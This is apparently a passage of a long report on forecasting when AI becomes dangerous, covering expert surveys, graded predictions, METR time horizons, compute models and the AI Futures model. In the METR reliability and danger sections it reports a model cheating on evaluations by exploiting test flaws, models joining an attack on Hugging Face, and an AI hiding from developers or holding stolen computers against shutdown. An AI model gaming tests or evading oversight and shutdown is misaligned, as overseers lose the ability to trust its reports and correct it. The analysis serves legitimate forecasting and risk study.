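The question asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, which gives the institute a way to settle it. But experts may recognise AGI late, particularly if it does well in most occupations and poorly in a few. A panellist who expects such a delay should give a later date than she expects AGI to arrive.

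Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, gives earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its community forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Sarma and colleagues note that the forecasts on both questions have moved from about 50 years away to about five, even though the harder question also requires robotic skills. Metaculus settles these questions with a fixed set of tests, so a system could pass them all and still fall short of top professionals in some occupations. This probably explains part of the 18-year difference from the panel's date. Another part may be that people who forecast AI in their spare time tend to expect more from it.

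### Asking about danger directly

Few surveys ask when AI will become dangerous. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would eventually cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The question set no deadline, so the answer is consistent with any timeline.

In late 2025, two research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 272 experts from 37 countries for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their estimates after reading one another's reasoning. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel put the probability of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions,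 five types remained above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

The study's broad definition of catastrophe weakens what would otherwise be the strongest expert evidence against the claim that danger is at least a decade away. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A wave of fraud or a long computer outage might cost $100 billion without killing anyone, and the headline figures don't separate that kind of harm from mass death. The list of risks also included inequality and unemployment, which AI could cause without being dangerous in the sense that matters here. The result does suggest that many experts see a real chance of very costly misuse within five years, but it provides much less evidence about loss of control.

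### Early predictions

Sceptics have good reason to distrust experts' dates, because some leading experts have been wrong by decades. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Muehlhauser, who reviewed these early forecasts, thought that later writers had exaggerated how widespread such optimism was.

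Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compiled a more systematic record in their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, which analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed looked much like current ones. People may choose dates about twenty years away because they are soon enough to be exciting but late enough that nobody will hold them to the prediction.

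The cluster has other possible explanations. People who expect human-level AI in 150 years seldom announce it, so any collection of published predictions will lean towards early dates. Some forecasters may also have believed that the chance of human-level AI arriving in the next year never changes, so the expected wait stays the same however much time passes. The similarity between failed and current predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction can have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date before 2012. The failures were therefore bound to be mostly fairly short forecasts, whatever the forecasters' skill.

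In AI Impacts' surveys, the date by which experts gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 45 years away in 2016, 24 years away in 2023 and 18 years away in 2024. These results also fit poorly with the idea that experts simply name a comfortable distance. The last two fall within the suspicious range, but a fixed habit of saying "twenty years" would not have produced the first. Armstrong and Sotala's most durable finding may be that expertise made no visible difference, which is a good reason to give little weight to any one expert's date, whether early or late.

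### Forecasts that have come due

More recent forecasts have typically erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters how likely an AI was to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, and their average answer was 2.3%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think met the gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). Showing that a forecaster was careless would take a run of similar errors, since events with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 cases.

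Benjamin Todd, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months, and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In the table below, the forecasts for the two tests are Todd's own, and both were higher than most panellists'.

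| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

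The panel's spring survey provides another example. Panelists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel may still prove right about the order of magnitude, but nearly all the progress it had expected over about eight months happened in three weeks.

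The largest miss was in mathematics. The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI Impacts published this result in September 2026, and that same month OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians have not yet fully checked it and may need years to do so. But by October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems. He had given only a 7% chance of such an advance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought solving hard problems with known answers was quite different from finding something new.

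These misses partly share a cause. Todd explains that AI progress sped up during 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which then continued. A forecaster who made that mistake would have been too low on mathematics, programming and revenue. The record therefore shows that people were slow to believe in one acceleration, not that they would always underestimate progress. If the trend had slowed, the same caution might have made their forecasts more accurate.

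Todd also admits to a mistake about scale. When a test score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had treated the rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%. People who make this mistake see a low score that hardly moves for a year and conclude that the skill is far off, when it may be only a few doublings away.

### Company leaders and bold predictions

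According to Todd, AI company leaders were the main group to err on the optimistic side, and only slightly. He suggests adjusting their forecasts, because what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. The leaders have commercial reasons to promise rapid progress, so it is surprising that their forecasts were more accurate than those of people without such reasons.

Past forecasts did worse in AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true on time. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

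Todd and AI Forecast Ledger conflict partly because they score predictions differently. Todd looks at how late a prediction was, while the ledger counts one that comes true a few months late as a miss. The ledger also covers only five predictions, chosen for being the most prominent, and these are likely to be bolder than average. But the subject of the prediction matters too. Hinton's prediction about an entire profession is more than five years overdue, so a correction of six to 18 months would not make it correct. By contrast, the forecasts that proved too slow in Todd's comparison mostly concerned test scores and sales.

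Some forecasts cannot be scored. According to Lee, Benaich scores his own predictions each year. In 2026 he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He called a prediction right only if every part of it came true. This is more honest than what most forecasters do. But his new prediction of "AGI 2027" doesn't define AGI, so he will have nothing comparable to check a year from now.

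### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might progress over the following years. It includes many specific numbers and has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. For each number, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on pace. Their overall figure was about 65%, which they raised to about 75% in July after more data had come in.

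At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario puts 24 months after publication would happen after 37 months, and at 75% it would happen after 32. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and human labour, the period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The scenario, which many readers dismissed as wild, was therefore too fast, but correcting its pace delays its dates by only a year or two.

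The individual results were uneven:

- The scenario expected AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. By September 2026 the scenario had become too cautious on this point: it gave the largest AI company $38 billion, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.
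- The length of coding tasks that AI could complete rose at 104% of the pace in the group's underlying model, but at only 66% of the pace in a graph that the group had published with an error in it.
- AI sped up AI research less than expected, mainly because the group had come to think that it had overestimated the effect at the start.

The graders were marking their own work and had to choose how to combine these results. They got 65% by grouping the predictions into categories. A simple average over individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. Choosing the less flattering method counts in their favour.

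A deeper limitation of the grading is that nothing that happened in 2025 could confirm or refute the scenario's most important claim, that AI will eventually accelerate AI research enough to produce superintelligence within about a year. Revenue, test scores and computing power belong to the early part of the scenario. A grade based on 2025 would also have been a poor guide to the speed-up of research, the quantity that mattered most in 2026. In February, that speed-up was one of the measures that lagged behind the scenario, but by November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead.

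### From benchmarks to dates for AGI

The early optimists and the recent forecasters made opposite mistakes, but the comparison is not quite fair to the optimists. Until someone builds AGI, a forecast of its date can be proven wrong only by being too early. Someone who predicted in 1965 that AGI would arrive in 1985 has been wrong for four decades, but nobody can yet show that a forecast of 2050 made today is too late. Every AGI date proven wrong so far would therefore be too early, even if most forecasters had been too cautious. Forecasts about benchmarks (standard tests such as FrontierMath) can be wrong in either direction, so they are better evidence of a forecaster's bias.

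Benchmark results are weaker evidence about AGI. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against, and benchmark results only partly fill this gap. A benchmark is easy to score, so developers can train towards it, whereas a whole occupation includes tasks that nobody has written down. Hinton's prediction about radiologists shows how much scoring well on a benchmark can differ from doing a job. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, even though the same people badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

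Forecasters still have some reason to bring their AGI dates forward. If a panellist chose 2050 partly because they expected AI to be mediocre at research mathematics until the 2040s, they should change the date when that expectation proves wrong. The panel's views have shifted a little. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. But there is no accepted way to convert an error about a test score into an error about AGI, and a panellist who thinks the last few occupations will be the obstacle to AGI can reasonably keep a late date while admitting they were wrong about mathematics.

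That defence does not work for misuse, which may need only one dangerous skill. Hacking depends on programming and finding software flaws, and forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve at similar skills. AISI made a similar error about hacking itself when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its Zero Energy network. For this kind of misuse, these recent underestimates are more relevant than the panel's median of 2050, which depends on when AI masters the last non-physical occupation.

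## Extrapolating measured progress

A forecaster who distrusts expert opinion can instead measure how fast AI has been improving and assume the rate will hold. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If the trend continues, then in 2027 or 2028 AI will be able to do programming tasks that take a skilled human a month. It is much less clear whether such AI would be dangerous.

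### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. The shortest tasks in its original set took people about a second, and the longest took 16 hours. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes one of the longer tasks, speeding up a program by running it on a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

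METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that very slow attempts affect less. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
2. METR gives the model the same tasks, with suitable software tools, and runs it six times on each. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
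3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half) and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because the model has to succeed more often.

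A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AI agents usually finish several times faster. The AI's success rate can vary widely among such tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks of similar length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the AI with someone new to the project, like a freelancer, who needs longer than a colleague who already knows the code.

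### From four minutes to a working week

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of the series up to February 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
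| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on a new set of tasks |

GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are about seven and a half doublings apart, which is one doubling every 4.7 months.

METR has revised some of these figures. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. On 3 March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the curves too flat or too steep for the data, which inflated recent models' horizons. Natural20's *The scariest chart in AI* gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours, apparently from before the correction. The corrected figure is 12 hours, a drop equivalent to only about a month of progress.

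By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the update's main results from the technology news site The Information: Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

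### Extending the line

A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times Opus 4.6's horizon, so reaching a month-long horizon would take 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9). Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 7.4 doublings. The expected date is the starting date plus the number of doublings times the doubling time.

The same calculation works for 80% success. The best starting point is Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes in spring 2026.

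| Success rate | Doubling time | Month-long horizon | Year-long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 50% | 7 months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 80% | 4 months | March 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 80% | 7 months | Summer 2029 | Autumn 2031 |

Requiring 80% success therefore delays the dates by about 10 months at the faster pace and 15 months at the slower one. A much stricter requirement, such as 99%, would delay them further. If Mythos Preview's curve kept its shape, its 99% horizon would be only about four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

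An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Each extra month in the doubling time delays the month-long horizon by 3.8 months and the year-long horizon by 7.4. An error in the starting point shifts both dates by the same amount. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but with a four-month doubling time, starting anywhere in that range makes the dates at most 5 months later or 10 months earlier.

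The doubling time has been getting shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

We can check the extrapolation against METR's November result. A 40-hour week is 1.7 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so a four-month doubling time predicts that AI would reach 40 hours in September 2026, the month OpenAI released Astra. A seven-month doubling time predicts February 2027. In January, METR's Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40, as she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The four-month doubling time has predicted 2026 better, though the match is less exact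 than it looks because the tasks changed.

The trend could also speed up or slow down. METR's original paper found that steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve heading towards infinity. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it notes that a curve that eventually levels off looks just like steady doubling early on. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% longer than the last, the year-long horizon arrives in mid-2029. If each takes 10% less time instead, it arrives in late 2027.

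AI would reach the year-long horizon as late as the end of 2036 only if the doubling time averaged almost 18 months from February 2026, more than four times the recent figure. A slowdown that large is possible, especially if spending on computing power stopped growing, but METR's data show no sign of one. Anyone who thinks dangerous AI is at least a decade away therefore needs a reason to expect such a slowdown or to think that time horizons are a poor guide to danger.

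### Epoch's index and OpenAI's perplexity scores

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. For example, GPT-5 mini scores 146 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Since then it has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast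 since October 2025 as it did before.

A point on the index has no everyday meaning, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. These rates agree well with METR's own figures. The agreement does not show that either measure predicts performance at ordinary work, because the rule comes from models that METR had already tested and both measures rely on tasks with checkable answers.

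In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of measure. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and perplexity measures how well they do it. If a model considers ten tokens equally likely at each step, its perplexity is 10. If it always predicts the right token with certainty, its perplexity is 1, the lowest possible value. For a text of *N* tokens, the formula is

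perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity for its base models, meaning models that have learned to predict text but have not yet had further training as assistants or reasoners. It measures them on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of their training data.

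*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A more recent model, at about 0.76, began solving important open problems in mathematics. These changes look small because the scale is logarithmic. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

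The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved steeply in 2026. Over the same three years, METR's time horizon rose from four minutes to about six hours. Perplexity therefore did not capture most of the period's progress, which came from training after the base model was complete. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable without changing its perplexity.

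The recent improvement is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that a second source of progress has resumed alongside the first. OpenAI attributes the improvement mostly to long-running research and investment in computing power, and only in small part to AI's own contributions. However, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the early scores are adjusted for this. Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement. Microsoft has reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for one of its own base models on the same code, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes the scale somewhat more useful for comparing companies, but does not settle either doubt.

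Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. At that level a model would typically give the correct token a probability of about one half. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so there is a limit to how low the score can go, and nobody knows where it is. Progress would appear to slow near that limit even if the models kept getting much better. The series is therefore evidence that progress has not stalled, but it cannot be used to predict when any particular danger will arrive.

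### How reliable the horizons are

METR's data are weakest for its longest tasks. Cotra explains that the task set she used in March contained far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR more often had to guess how long people would take on the long ones. Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to determine the limit of the model's ability.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much uncertainty in the human task times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. That would shift the whole trend line without changing its slope, so with a doubling time of four months, the projected dates would move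 by only about five months. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would be more serious because it could distort the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a tenfold increase. Between GPT-4 and o1, models moved through most of this easier range, so METR's data may exaggerate how fast AI improved in 2023 and 2024. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with task length roughly as METR assumes, so the unevenness gives no reason to discount the rapid growth since then.

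Cheating causes a larger problem. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that later attacked Hugging Face, and caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested in the same set-up. In some tasks the model exploited flaws in the test to find out how METR would mark its work. Sol's time horizon ranges from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treats cheating attempts.

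That range covers 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress. Neither way of scoring cheating gives a good estimate of ability. If METR counts it as failure, it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and if METR counts it as success, it credits the model with work it did not do. The problem will get worse if better models also become better at hiding how they got their answers.

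Models can also reach the top of a test's scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability, so it cannot show how much the next model has improved. A high score can also depend on the software the model runs with. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it ran with the test's neutral software instead of software that uses OpenAI's own features, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

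Harder tests solve this problem for a time, but each one requires people to spend weeks or months on single tasks so that METR has human times to compare the AI with. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, AI could outgrow tests faster than anyone can collect those times.

### How much carries over to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a definite answer, and the AI rarely has to deal with other people or share limited resources. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that because of these differences, and what he calls a small and biased sample of human testers, we can learn almost nothing from the graph about AI's effects on the world. He points out that in METR's original paper, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

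That result is from early 2025, and a low success rate can still rise quickly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly between fields. Witkin's criticism therefore applies more to treating "12 hours" as a fact about jobs in general than to the claim that AI is improving exponentially.

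METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In another, models marked philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These are notable failures for models that can do a week of programming. AI would also need this kind of judgement to take over AI research, where choosing what to test matters as much as writing the code.

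The most detailed evidence from real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often the company's agents complete its research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Even in October, the agents failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, although METR's tests give Astra a horizon of about a week. The agents were also much better at some types of work than others, completing 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

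Naam argues from such data that benchmark trends badly exaggerate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for unclear or impossible tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, who may need up to ten times as long as an expert in the field. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

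Naam also argues that the gap is growing, and here the choice of success rate makes a large difference. Curves like METR's, fitted to OpenAI's two pairs of figures, give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling every 19 months. If both trends continued, AI would complete month-long research tasks half the time by 2029, but would not complete them 80% of the time until the early 2040s.

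The later date is the strongest support for a long timeline in these measurements, but it is not very reliable. It depends on extending a curve from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of a few minutes, about which OpenAI's figures in the table give no information. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have given their agents harder or vaguer tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. The 50% trend is more reliable because it stays close to the data, and it is only slightly slower than METR's.

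Another obstacle is that AI may speed up coding without speeding up the other work needed to release software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). One would expect roughly this result if writing code made up a third of the work behind a release and the rest went no faster. Such bottlenecks delay AI's effects on the economy, but they would matter less to a criminal who needs one working piece of malicious code and doesn't have to satisfy customers.

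### Why no horizon marks the start of danger

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's graph does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. A time horizon describes capability, and a catastrophe also requires a harmful tendency and an opportunity to act on it. Of two models with the same horizon, one might attack a real company when a test seemed impossible and the other might not.

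Even if task length is a good measure of capability, it is a poor guide to harm. An hour spent exploiting the right flaw in a power company's network could do more harm than a month spent rewriting accounting software. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, which fits its time horizon quite well, but we can't infer from this what time horizon an attacker would need against a company that defends itself.

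The success rate an AI needs to be dangerous also depends on the type of danger. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that 50% success is very valuable when someone checks the output but disastrous when it goes straight to a customer. A hacker who can try a thousand targets may need far less than 50%. An AI that has to hide from its developers for months may need to be right almost every time, because one mistake could expose it. If reliability at OpenAI really is growing slowly, that is therefore more reassuring about a hidden loss of control than about hacking.

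METR also tests agents one at a time, whereas about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A group can divide up a job that is too long for any single agent, so one agent's horizon does not limit what many can do together. METR's method cannot place the most feared abilities on its scale, such as keeping control of stolen computers while a company tries to shut the AI down, because nobody has timed skilled people doing the same thing. Forecasters who use time horizons to predict when AI will automate its own development face a similar gap, and have to decide for themselves how long a horizon that would require.

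## Models of computing power and automated AI research

A forecaster who uses measured trends to predict when AI research will be automated has to decide how capable the AI must be and whether progress will speed up once AI does part of the research. Models of AI development make both choices explicit. An influential model from 2020 gave a date of about 2050, while a newer one contributed to the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

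### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the older model in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She wanted to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how to build it, so she used living things as a guide to estimate how much computing power it would take to train.

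Her smallest anchor was the computation in a human upbringing. A brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. Her largest anchor was evolution, with about 10⁴¹ operations in the nervous systems of all our ancestors. The anchors in between included neural networks about the size of a brain, which need more training if they have to act for a long time before getting feedback on their performance.

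Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. She then projected the largest training run anyone could afford, assuming that chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow and better algorithms would halve the computing power required every two or three years. Her forecast was the date when the affordable run would become large enough, with a median around 2050.

In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040 and gave a 35% chance by 2036. One of her main reasons was that she had lowered the level of capability she thought was required. AI that could automate AI research might be enough, because it could then develop whatever was still missing.

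Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of AI, objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the computing power a brain uses is almost no guide to what a machine built on different principles would need. The anchors also span 17 orders of magnitude, so Cotra's forecast depends heavily on how she weighted them. At least one anchor now looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the anchor based on a human upbringing, yet GPT-4 was not transformative.

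Her assumption about algorithms erred in the other direction. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years that would reduce the requirement by a factor of about 30,000, whereas halving every two and a half years would reduce it by a factor of 16. The estimate covers only abilities that language models already had, so it may not apply to transformative AI. But it shows how much such forecasts depend on the speed of research, which Cotra's model fixed in advance.

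### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model does without the brain and lets the speed of research change. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company can double it by using twice as many chips, or by finding a method that needs half as many for the same result. The model's main feedback runs as follows:

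1. AI takes over some of the coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster.
2. The company runs more experiments, as far as its computing power allows.
3. What it learns depends on research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. Better AI improves this too.
4. The results make the algorithms more efficient, with diminishing returns as the easy ideas run out.
5. Better algorithms and larger training runs raise effective compute. The next AI is more capable, and the cycle starts again.

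Whether this cycle speeds up or dies away depends largely on how quickly the returns to research diminish. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the rate of research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, each takes 21% less time than the last, and progress becomes explosive until something else limits it. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, and progress slows even though no human is involved. Nobody knows *r* with any precision. The formula also ignores the computing power that experiments need, which doesn't grow just because algorithms improve.

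The model also needs an anchor, which is an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder will take. The model originally used METR's time horizons for this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this approach has huge weaknesses, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In August they added two alternatives: AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at those companies.

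They prefer uplift, and illustrate it with a simple model. If *U* is the uplift today, *A* is the uplift an automated coder would provide and *d* is the doubling time of uplift minus one, the automated coder arrives after

*d* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates:

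| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
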